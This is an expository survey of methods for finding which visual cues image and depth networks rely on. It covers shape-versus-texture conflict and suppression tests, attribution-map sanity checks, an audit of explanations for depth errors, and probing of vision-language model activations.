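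Removing a background can also lower accuracy on some images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 75.8 to 85.7 percent, but where the background had matched the bird, it fell from 98.1 to 93.0 percent. This fall combines the loss of a helpful cue with any damage from the editing, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

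### The experiment behind "texture bias"

For several years, the best-known claim about cues in image classifiers was that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and people recognise them by shape. The claim comes from a cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first tried removing texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but their training had included no such images, so unfamiliarity could have caused the errors.

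They therefore used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 more natural-looking images. ResNet-50 classified one of these, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, 17.2 percent for VGG-16, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet and 42.9 percent for AlexNet.

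Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias of convolutional networks to the training data, though many researchers concluded that it was inherent in the networks. When Geirhos's team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, it classified images by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time.

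### Burgert's objections and experiment

Burgert and colleagues argue that a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous, and that a network may depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs. They also criticise the images, in which the "texture" of a chair is a pattern of many small chairs, complete with their colours and parts of their outlines. The texture also fills the background, so a network that adds up local evidence is more likely to choose it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

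For their own test, they chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, in one of five versions, and picked a category from a list of words. The versions were the original, a three-by-three shuffle to disrupt global shape, a six-by-six shuffle to disrupt local shape, a bilateral filter and greyscale. The networks classified the same images. The table gives accuracy on each version as a share of accuracy on the originals:

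| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

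Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This held for 88 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with exceptions such as zebra, corn and stone wall. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, the networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted, with no change to the architecture. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 remained very sensitive to this disruption despite newer training recipes, so training is not the only factor. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the edges that shuffling creates, because modern recipes often erase rectangles from training images or paste in rectangles from others, which leaves similar edges.

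Whether shape or texture ranks higher depends a lot on the grid size. The three-by-three shuffle harmed the basic ResNet-50 slightly less than smoothing did, and the six-by-six shuffle harmed it far more. But the six-by-six shuffle also removed most of the shape information by Burgert's own measure, while smoothing left half of the texture. People also lost far more accuracy from the six-by-six shuffle than from smoothing, which suggests that the shuffle was the harsher operation. Comparing the model with people gives stronger evidence. The basic ResNet-50 kept 36 percent as much accuracy as people did under the six-by-six shuffle and 81 percent as much under smoothing. It is therefore unusually sensitive to disruption of local structure, although the test cannot show that texture matters little to it.

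### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. Removing colour did the most damage on most medical datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. On satellite images, smoothing did much more harm than on everyday photographs, and removing colour also hurt. Shuffling did less harm on both kinds of image than on everyday photographs. This makes sense because a field or a housing estate looks much the same with its parts rearranged.

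Part of the difference could come from the filter, because the same setting removes more from some images than from others. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, applied one smoothing method to six datasets and measured how similar each image remained to its original. The average similarity was 0.999 for sketches and 0.699 for photographs of dogs. Smoothing barely changed the sketches, so high accuracy on smoothed sketches is little evidence that a network can handle smoothing.

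Their results also show that texture can be the better cue. A network modified to favour shape did 3.1 percentage points better than the standard one on sketches, but its accuracy at telling dog breeds apart was 45.0 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the standard network.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) responded to Burgert's study in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that the loss of accuracy after suppressing a cue depends on both how much the model relies on the cue and how much useful information the operation destroyed, so two operations are comparable only if they destroy similar amounts of information.

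To measure the destruction without using the networks, they describe each image by hand-designed features that record patterns of different sizes in different regions. They then find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories in the original images. Separability, J, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an operation is

SDI = 1 - J_suppressed/J_original

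If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly instead of cutting it up as patch shuffling does. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which reverses Burgert's ranking.

Jiang and colleagues also changed both operations, and that change, rather than the matching, may have reversed the result. At a single illustrative setting, without any matching, four of their five networks already lost more from blur. Blur is also less selective than the bilateral filter. It reduced their two measures of edge structure to 0.79 and 0.57, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from damaged outlines. Running Burgert's original operations at matched SDI values would separate the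 effect of the matching from that of the new operations.

### Whether the results contradict each other

Conflict tests measure which cue wins when two disagree, while suppression tests measure how much accuracy depends on a cue when the others still agree. The same network could therefore appear to prefer texture in a conflict test and rely on shape in a suppression test. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat supplies 3 units of evidence from shape and 4 from texture, and the network needs 5 to recognise the cat. If the texture comes from an elephant instead, the elephant wins by 4 to 3. Now suppose each cue in the original photograph is suppressed as strongly as it was by Burgert's operations. Shuffling leaves 18 percent of the shape evidence, for a total of 4.54, so the network fails to recognise the cat. Smoothing leaves 52 percent of the texture evidence, for a total of 5.08, so the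 network still recognises it.

If both operations removed 60 percent of their cue, the totals would be 5.2 after shuffling and 4.6 after smoothing, and the apparent contradiction would disappear. Real networks do not just add up evidence, and removing a preferred cue may have little effect if another cue carries the same information. But a disagreement like this one can arise solely because one operation removes more of its cue than the other.

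The conflict result also depends on the images. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture the original conflict images contained. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 percent and 20 percent.

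One study made new images that show one cue clearly at a time, using categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, or mainly by texture, such as brain coral. It scored each network by how high it ranked the right category among all its answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. This third kind of measurement shows how well each cue works by itself. However, the shape and texture categories differ, so the result also depends partly on which categories are easier to recognise.

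*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that encoders trained with guidance from language do so less. The evidence indicates that standard networks often follow texture in repainted images, but how much they need it in ordinary photographs is unsettled.

### Low-frequency shortcuts

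Frequency filtering can remove cues other than texture and object shape. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine grain. They studied tasks in which fine patterns should matter most, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground.

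They first trained a ResNet-50 on unfiltered images and removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images. Most of the network's accuracy depended on a few of the lowest bands, which they associate with shading, backgrounds and camera effects. They then removed the lowest bands from both the training and test images and trained a new network. Its accuracy was up to 10 percent higher, and on tissue samples it rose from 84 to 88 percent. The first network had therefore made too little use of fine detail that would have improved its accuracy, even on test images from the same source as the training images.

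The benefit was larger when conditions changed. Fog mostly alters low frequencies, and it reduced accuracy on these tasks by as much as 70 percent. Training and testing without the lowest bands raised accuracy in fog by up to 40 percent, but it could also make networks more vulnerable to blur, since they relied on the detail that blur destroys.

Rescaling could also explain the higher accuracy. Low frequencies account for most of the variation in an image, so when Şirin and colleagues removed them and rescaled each filtered dataset by its own mean and standard deviation, they amplified the fine detail that remained. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on amplified cues, so the fine detail may have become easier to learn, whether or not the low frequencies were misleading. Amplifying the fine detail without removing the low frequencies would test this.

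Large pretrained models gave mixed results on the ground images. With the encoder frozen and only a final layer retrained, accuracy rose by up to 1.5 percent for DINOv2, stayed level for the larger DINOv3 and fell sharply for CLIP. Şirin and colleagues infer that CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies. But its encoder had not been trained on filtered images, so some of the drop may come from their unfamiliar appearance.

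### Cues that persist inside a network

An investigator can also try to remove a cue after the network has begun processing the image, for example by replacing the activations at the cue's location. Wang and Lu report that this stops working partway through the network. They describe classifiers as continuing to use a cue after its removal.

They start with two versions of an image, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they take the activations from the cue's location in the second version, put them into the network's processing of the first, and let it finish. The result is a withdrawability score:

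W = (z_original - z_replaced)/(z_original - z_removed)

Each z is the network's score for the class it originally predicted. Suppose that score is 8 for an image of a bird on water and 5 with the water removed. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, then W = 2.7/3 = 0.9, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, then W = 0.3/3 = 0.1.

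In 86 to 93 percent of the cases studied, W fell to a low value and stayed there. The median drop came 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. By then, the difference between the two versions had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's location. This is expected, because convolutions pass information to neighbouring positions, much as they do with zero padding, and transformers exchange it between patches. Corrections made before W fell gave accuracy 6 to 9 percentage points higher on the hardest group of images than corrections made afterward.

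The finding means that seeing no change after masking a region in a late layer is poor evidence that the network didn't use that region. A suppression test should normally alter the image itself, and a small effect from a late internal change should be checked against the effect of an earlier one. The finding doesn't mean that a network retains something that was never in its input. Wang and Lu measure every replacement against removing the cue from the image, which counts as complete removal by definition.

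### Choosing a test and matching strengths

Putting cues in conflict is better when the concern is that two cues will disagree, as image row and distance from the horizon do when a camera tilts. Suppressing a cue is better when it may go missing, such as the shadow under a car on an overcast day. Some cues, such as an object's vertical position in the image, can be changed but not removed, so conflict is the only option. Suppression is also useful for a first search, because it can reveal an important cue before the investigator knows which cue to set against it.

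Comparing two suppressed cues requires some further precautions:

- Vary the strength of each operation and compare whole curves. A single setting can reverse the ranking, as the two grid sizes did for ResNet-50.
- Measure the damage separately on each dataset, including damage to cues that were supposed to survive.
- Match strengths by a measure that does not come from the model under test, such as category separability or human accuracy. Each has its own bias, so a ranking that holds under both is more convincing.
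- Use at least two operations for each cue, and add a control that reproduces the side effects alone, like Burgert's grid lines.
- Suppress cues together as well as separately. If two cues carry the same information, removing either may cost nothing, while removing both causes failure.

Another way to match strengths is by the accuracy models keep. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate calibration images to choose strengths at which the median model keeps about 75, 50 and 25 percent of its above-chance accuracy. This works well for comparing models or preparing a later conflict test, but it cannot show which cue a model relies on more, because it makes the accuracy losses equal in advance.

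## Mapping the pixels a model uses, and testing the explanation

Investigators have to choose a cue before running a conflict or suppression test. They can make an attribution map without choosing one, because the map marks the pixels credited with a model's output, whatever those pixels contain. But the map shows only where those pixels are, so investigators still have to find out which property of the image there affects the output.

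Suppose one depth network estimates a car's distance from the image row of the shadow beneath it, and another from the shadow's width. Changing the shadow's pixels changes both networks' estimates, so both maps highlight the shadow, but they don't show which cue each network uses. Moving the shadow up the image without changing its width would show this, because only the first network's estimate would change.

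### Different methods, different maps

The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that calculates 3a + 0.5b from two pixels a and b, the gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b. Another method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. If a = 0 and b = 4, this gives 0 for a and 2 for b, which reverses the ranking. Both maps are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product measures how much each pixel adds to the output compared with a value of zero.

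Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser, smoother map. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the output changes.

These methods were mostly designed for classifiers, which have a single score to explain, but a depth network outputs a distance for every pixel. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) argues that the methods therefore don't apply directly to depth networks. One can still compute a map for a chosen part of the output, and *Shedding Light on Depth* (2025) applies gradient maps and integrated gradients to two depth networks.

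### The fewest pixels that give the same depth map

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, designed a method for depth networks that explains the whole output at once. It looks for the smallest set of pixels from which the network produces nearly the same depth map:

1. Freeze the trained depth network N and run it on the full image I, which gives the depth map Y = N(I).
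2. Give the same image to another network, G, which outputs a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. Multiply the image by the mask and run N on the result, which gives a new depth map Ŷ.
4. Calculate the loss, which is the difference between Y and Ŷ plus λ times the average mask value.
5. Adjust G to lower the loss, leave N unchanged, and repeat over the training images.

λ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. Hu and colleagues normalise each image first, so a mask value of zero replaces a pixel with an average colour. They also tried optimising a mask for each image directly, without G, but this gave noisy maps.

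To check the method, they rounded the mask values to 0 or 1 and measured the error of the resulting depth maps on indoor images:

| λ | Pixels kept | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.568 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 0.668 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.882 |

The analysis uses λ = 5, where the error is 37 percent higher than with the full image. The kept pixels therefore contain much but not all of the information the network needs.

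The masks looked similar for four different networks. They often followed edges, but not always the strongest ones. In one room, the mask left out the strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet and kept a weaker edge where the cabinet met the wall. In a road scene, the mask kept a guard rail and left out the white line on the road. When Hu and colleagues used an ordinary edge map as the mask, the depth estimates were less accurate.

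The masks also covered the insides of objects, especially small ones. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise these objects and use their size to estimate distance. The masks cannot confirm this, and in the pasted-car tests, four other networks did not use size in road scenes.

In every KITTI image, the mask strongly highlighted the region around the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road converge. Hu and colleagues offer two explanations: the vanishing point is a strong cue to the geometry of a scene, and training may give distant regions more weight because they produce large errors in metres. The loss used to train G also compares distances, which could add to the effect. A network that locates the horizon would need this region, but the highlighting alone is weak evidence that the network does so. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this more directly with tilted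 crops.

The method finds pixels that are enough for the network, but the network may use different ones when it has the full image. The outline of each kept patch is also part of N's input, so the mask can add edges that were not in the photograph.

It also gives one map for the whole output. Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues used occlusion in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation* to make separate maps for different parts of the depth map. They tested two versions of Depth Anything on 110 underwater images and found that the influential pixels differed between the background and the rest of the scene. Many of the pixels that most affected an object's estimated distance were outside the object. However, covering an object with black leaves a silhouette of the same shape in the same place, so the maps give little evidence of whether the networks use shape or vertical position.

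### Rendering the features a spacecraft network needs

Another approach is to build a scene containing the visual cues the network needs. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) does this for a network that estimates a spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) from one image. The method uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that stores the colour and density of every point in a three-dimensional scene and can render the scene from any viewpoint.

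A NeRF normally learns from photographs, but Legrand and colleagues trained theirs through the pose network. The NeRF renders the spacecraft in a known pose, the frozen pose network estimates the pose from the rendering, and the error determines how to adjust the NeRF. Each adjustment averages over ten images, which helps the NeRF build one object whose pose the network can estimate from every side. After 1,000 adjustments, which take about half an hour, the renderings show mostly structural edges and features that break the spacecraft's symmetry, such as antennas and sun sensors. The pose network was about as accurate on these renderings as on the synthetic images used to train it.

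Legrand and colleagues then compared two pose networks. The original had learned to estimate the spacecraft's pose and to locate 11 fixed points on it, including its corners and antenna tips. The other had learned only to estimate the pose. In the renderings for the pose-only network, the thin side antennas disappeared and the texture of the solar panels appeared. On laboratory images lit by a sun lamp, the pose-only network's average orientation error was 34.9 degrees, compared with 15.5 degrees for the original.

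The texture fits the idea that the pose-only network learned details of the synthetic images that don't carry over to real ones. But one pair of networks is weak evidence, and a better test would be to change the panel texture and measure the error. The renderings also contained only the spacecraft's pixels, with everything else set to black. The NeRF may therefore have taken the spacecraft's outline from them, so the method could miss how much the pose network depends on that outline.

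### Maps that ignore the model

A map can look convincing because it highlights the object, where a person would expect the evidence to be. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what the original network learned should change in both cases.

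The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave mixed results: the signs of its values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had random weights.

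As in the two-pixel example, multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the model's weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore appears in the map of any network, including an untrained one.

Later work complicates these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that some similarity scores can stay high because structure from the image survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. The checks are more useful for rejecting methods than for confirming that they work.

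In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can distinguish a learned shortcut from a feature that merely stands out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the uneven split learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC (a ranking score) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

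All five attribution methods gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been informative, uninformative or absent in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3 percent. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

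Some of that highlighting may be accurate. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the unevenly watermarked ones, so the watermark influenced their answers. A map can correctly show that a pixel affected an answer even if the model has learned no association between that pixel and the label.

Another of Clark's experiments is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained new networks on the same pictures, stored with large numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with two of the five methods, adding the watermark lowered the importance assigned to its area. Those maps depended heavily on how the file encodes brightness. The study used one type of convolutional network and default settings, so other networks or settings may do better. Still, a bright logo in a map is poor evidence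 of a shortcut unless the same logo is much fainter in the map of a model that could not have learned the shortcut.

### Finding a cue nobody suspected

Even a map that depends on the model may not help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they added an artificial signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They first confirmed that the models trained on these images used the signal, by adding it to images of other classes and checking that the answer switched more than 85 percent of the time.

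When the images contained a visible signal, the maps usually highlighted it, even for normal models, which ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

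They also compared maps for images without the signal, as an investigator who had never noticed the tag might do. For three of the four methods, a defective model's maps differed from a normal model's, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But somebody with only one model could not make this comparison, and a difference would not identify the cause.

A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gave similar results. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For a defective model, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible spurious signals, so the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and used a different tool, which measures how much a concept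 the user names affects the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Newer methods combine the maps of many images, as Achara and colleagues' method does. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises the maps by the objects and regions they highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) runs statistical tests on a whole dataset.

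Maps are also harder to interpret when the cue is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained to rely on a marker. On marked images, the peak of the map fell on the marker 96 percent of the time for a gradient map and 100 percent for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it fell on the marker's usual place 56 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. An investigator would then see ordinary background highlighted, with nothing to suggest a marker. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead traces an error back to pixels in the training images, where the marker is visible.

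### An audit of explanations for depth errors

Explanations of a model's errors need testing too. For example, an engineer who sees that a depth map is wrong along the edge of a chair might conclude that the network has trouble with boundaries. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations like this in a November 2026 audit of eight depth models.

The audit first rescales each depth map to fit the measured distances. A pixel fails if its estimate is still wrong by a factor of more than 1.25, and connected groups of at least 25 failing pixels form a region. For the smallest version of Depth Anything V2, 2.7 percent of pixels failed, in 6,325 regions across 654 indoor images. The audit then labels regions as boundaries, thin objects, textureless surfaces or reflections, using simple formulas that each combine up to three measured properties. A hand-written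 rule covers poor lighting. If nothing fits well enough, the region remains ambiguous.

Ali and colleagues put these labels through four tests, mostly using the errors of that one model.

The labels were compared with human annotations of objects, surfaces and edges. The boundary label had an AUC of 0.85 on NYU, a set of indoor photographs whose training images were used to fit the formulas. Its AUC was 0.81 on Hypersim, a set of synthetic scenes, and 0.69 on iBims-1, which has laser-measured distances. On NYU and Hypersim, the label and the annotations both drew on the same depth data, so they were bound to agree to some extent. The iBims-1 result is the fairest of the three because its edges were drawn by hand.

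On each dataset, a single property did as well as the full formula. The share of a region's pixels on a depth edge scored 0.85 on NYU, and the size of the depth step scored 0.68 on iBims-1. When Ali and colleagues excused any failing pixel that had a correct estimate within two pixels, only 34 percent of the boundary errors remained. In most boundary errors, then, the model or the alignment between the camera and the depth sensor had put the edge a pixel or two out of place.

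The reflection label did well on both sets of real photographs, with an AUC of 0.82 for iBims-1 and 0.83 for NYU. On the synthetic Hypersim scenes its AUC was only 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The label relied mainly on the share of missing sensor readings nearby. Depth sensors often fail on mirrors and windows, so the audit had learned a shortcut that works on real data, treating gaps in the readings as a sign of a reflective surface. Hypersim's scenes are synthetic and have no gaps, and none of its 3,279 regions received the label. Reflections do seem to cause errors, because removing the shine from the synthetic images reduced the error most where the shine had been strongest.

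Five people chose a cause for each of 300 regions without seeing the audit's labels. The labels matched the raters' consensus 22 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement, which implies that chance alone would give a match about 18 percent of the time. On the regions the audit did label, it was right 25 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common cause would have scored 33 percent.

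The raters agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.32 on a similar scale. Three of them had also co-written the study, and the other two took only about four seconds per region. Their consensus is therefore too uncertain to establish that the labels are wrong. But kappa was no higher (0.04) for the three most consistent raters, so disagreement among the raters probably doesn't explain the whole result.

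**Image edits.** If a label names the true cause of an error, removing that cause should reduce the error more than the same edit does in similar regions without the label. Enlarging the input by half was the only one of four edits to pass this test. It helped boundary regions more than other regions, which makes sense if the edges are a pixel or two out of place. Ali and colleagues call this result exploratory because they changed the comparison after an earlier failure. Enlarging thin objects, brightening dark regions and adding texture to plain ones had no reliable effect. These failures don't rule out the causes, because an edit may not fully remove the cause it targets.

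**Fine-tuning.** A correct diagnosis might be expected to help with training. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the final part of the model several times, giving extra weight to the regions labelled as boundaries. For comparison, they moved the same weights to random places or gave them to all failing regions. The table shows the average relative error on boundary pixels in the test images:

| Fine-tuning | Error on boundary pixels |
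|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 9.3% |
| Boundary regions given 5% of the loss | 9.8% |
| Boundary regions given 10% | 10.4% |
| Boundary regions given 20% | 11.3% |
| Random regions given 20% | 9.3% |
| All failing regions given 20% | 9.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error, but concentrating on the diagnosed regions cancelled almost all of the improvement. Extra weight on textureless regions also increased errors on walls and ceilings at 20 percent, though not reliably at 5 or 10 percent. In one training run, error on the weighted boundary regions of the training images was 0.173, compared with 0.312 under equal weighting. The model seems to have learned those particular regions, probably including places where the measured edge was slightly wrong.

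The fine-tuning result comes from one model and one dataset, with most of the network frozen, and all the images in the audit were indoor scenes. A loss designed for sharp edges might still help. But the experiment shows that a well-supported description of an error is not always enough to fix it.

### Before accepting an explanation

Ali and colleagues recommend several checks for explanations of errors. Together with the tests of attribution maps, they suggest the following:

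- State the property as well as the place. "The network uses the row of the shadow's lower edge" makes a prediction, and "the network uses the shadow" hardly does.
- Make the same map for an untrained network and, if possible, for one that could not have learned the cue. Compare both with an edge detector.
- Test the explanation on data from a different sensor or source, which played no part in forming it.
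- Compare it with the best single property and with always giving the most common answer.
- Check whether the errors disappear when a shift of a pixel or two is allowed.
- Ask people who have not seen the explanation, and report how well they agree with each other.
- Change the proposed cause in the image, and make the same change in similar regions where the explanation doesn't apply.
- Test any remedy against ordinary training, random targets and simple extra weight on all errors.

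## Reading and changing a model's internal representations

When a vision-language model wrongly answers that the higher of two objects is farther away, its internal activations may contain no better evidence about distance, or they may contain the correct order even though the answer follows height. Tests that change the image and record the answer cannot distinguish these cases, because the wrong answers look the same. To correct the error, the model would have to acquire the missing information in the first case, but only use what it already has in the second. Investigators therefore train probes to read a quantity from the activations, then change the activations to see whether the answer changes.

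### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe takes a list of activations x and calculates

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes w and b but not the model being studied. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

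A probe can also do well for uninteresting reasons, and each needs its own control:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Whether the probe can score well by memorising or by guessing the common answer |
| Probe an untrained network | Whether the architecture alone passes the information on |
| Replace the activations with pixel coordinates | Whether the objects' positions are enough |
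| Replace the image with a blank or unrelated one | Whether the wording of the question gives the answer away |
| Test on a different kind of image | Whether the probe reads something that only accompanied the quantity in training |

A model may not use the information a probe finds, even if the probe passes every control, just as a classifier can contain traces of the camera without relying on them. Researchers usually then strengthen the signal the probe found and check whether the model's answers improve. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can also mislead.

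They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Question | Probe | Model's answers | Answers with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

Amplifying the activations that encoded "above" and "below" raised the model's accuracy on questions about these positions from 59 to 79 percent. The same change raised accuracy by almost as much when the image was a grey rectangle, so the improvement had little to do with vision. Without the grey rectangle test, it could have been mistaken for visual knowledge that the model had but wasn't using.

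The model tended to answer "above", but that alone cannot explain the probe's 94 percent accuracy, because always giving the more common answer would be right only 69 percent of the time. However, the model was about 70 percent accurate on grey images when both answers were weighted equally, so the questions themselves must contain some information. For example, lamps are usually above tables. The probe may therefore have relied partly on the names of the objects.

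On questions about depth, the model did worse with the image than without it. It extracted relevant information from the image but applied it in reverse. Liao and colleagues found broadly the same three patterns in 13 other models, though the reversal appeared mainly in larger ones.

### What pretrained encoders contain

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, used probes to look for six depth cues in 20 pretrained encoders. Each cue has a task that requires it. Four are yes-or-no questions, with a chance rate of 50 percent. For the horizon and the vanishing point, an estimate counts as right if its error is below a set limit. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the encoders:

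| Task | CLIP | DINOv2 | Depth Anything V2 | CroCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the horizon | 27.6 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 56.6 |
| Match a shadow to its object | 62.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Tell whether an object is partly hidden | 58.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 69.2 |
| Locate the vanishing point | 58.4 | 94.5 | 96.9 | 74.5 |
| Tell which object is really larger | 68.4 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 75.6 |
| Order two regions by texture density | 66.7 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

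DINOv2 learned from images without labels, captions or depth measurements, yet it came close to Depth Anything V2 on most tasks. CroCo, which learned to reconstruct hidden parts of one view of a scene from another view, did best of the 20 encoders on texture density. The two other encoders trained on several views also came in the top four. Danier and colleagues suggest that seeing the same surface from different positions teaches an encoder about fine surface detail.

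The horizon result is relevant to the contact-point formula, Z = fY/(y - yh), because the formula uses the horizon's position, yh, which a fixed table from image rows to metres ignores. Danier and colleagues rotated the images by up to 30 degrees in either direction, so guessing the same horizon for every image would not have worked. Depth Anything V2 therefore contains a usable estimate of the horizon, although the probe cannot show that the model's distance estimates depend on it.

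These probes were small nonlinear networks. Linear probes did worse on every task and were close to chance on shadows. A more powerful probe can find information encoded in more complicated ways, but it can also learn part of the task itself. To rule out the possibility that position alone was enough to solve the tasks, Danier and colleagues gave the same probes only pixel coordinates.

Encoders that did better on the six tasks were also better at estimating depth, and this had little to do with how well they classified photographs. The correlation suggests that the cues help, but both abilities could come from better training. Danier and colleagues ran a more direct test by fine-tuning DINOv2 on the six tasks, and found that training on the cues helped slightly. Depth accuracy rose from 87.8 to 88.5 percent when they combined the new features with the original ones. It fell to 87.1 percent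 with the new features alone, and to 87.6 percent when they added random noise to the original features instead.

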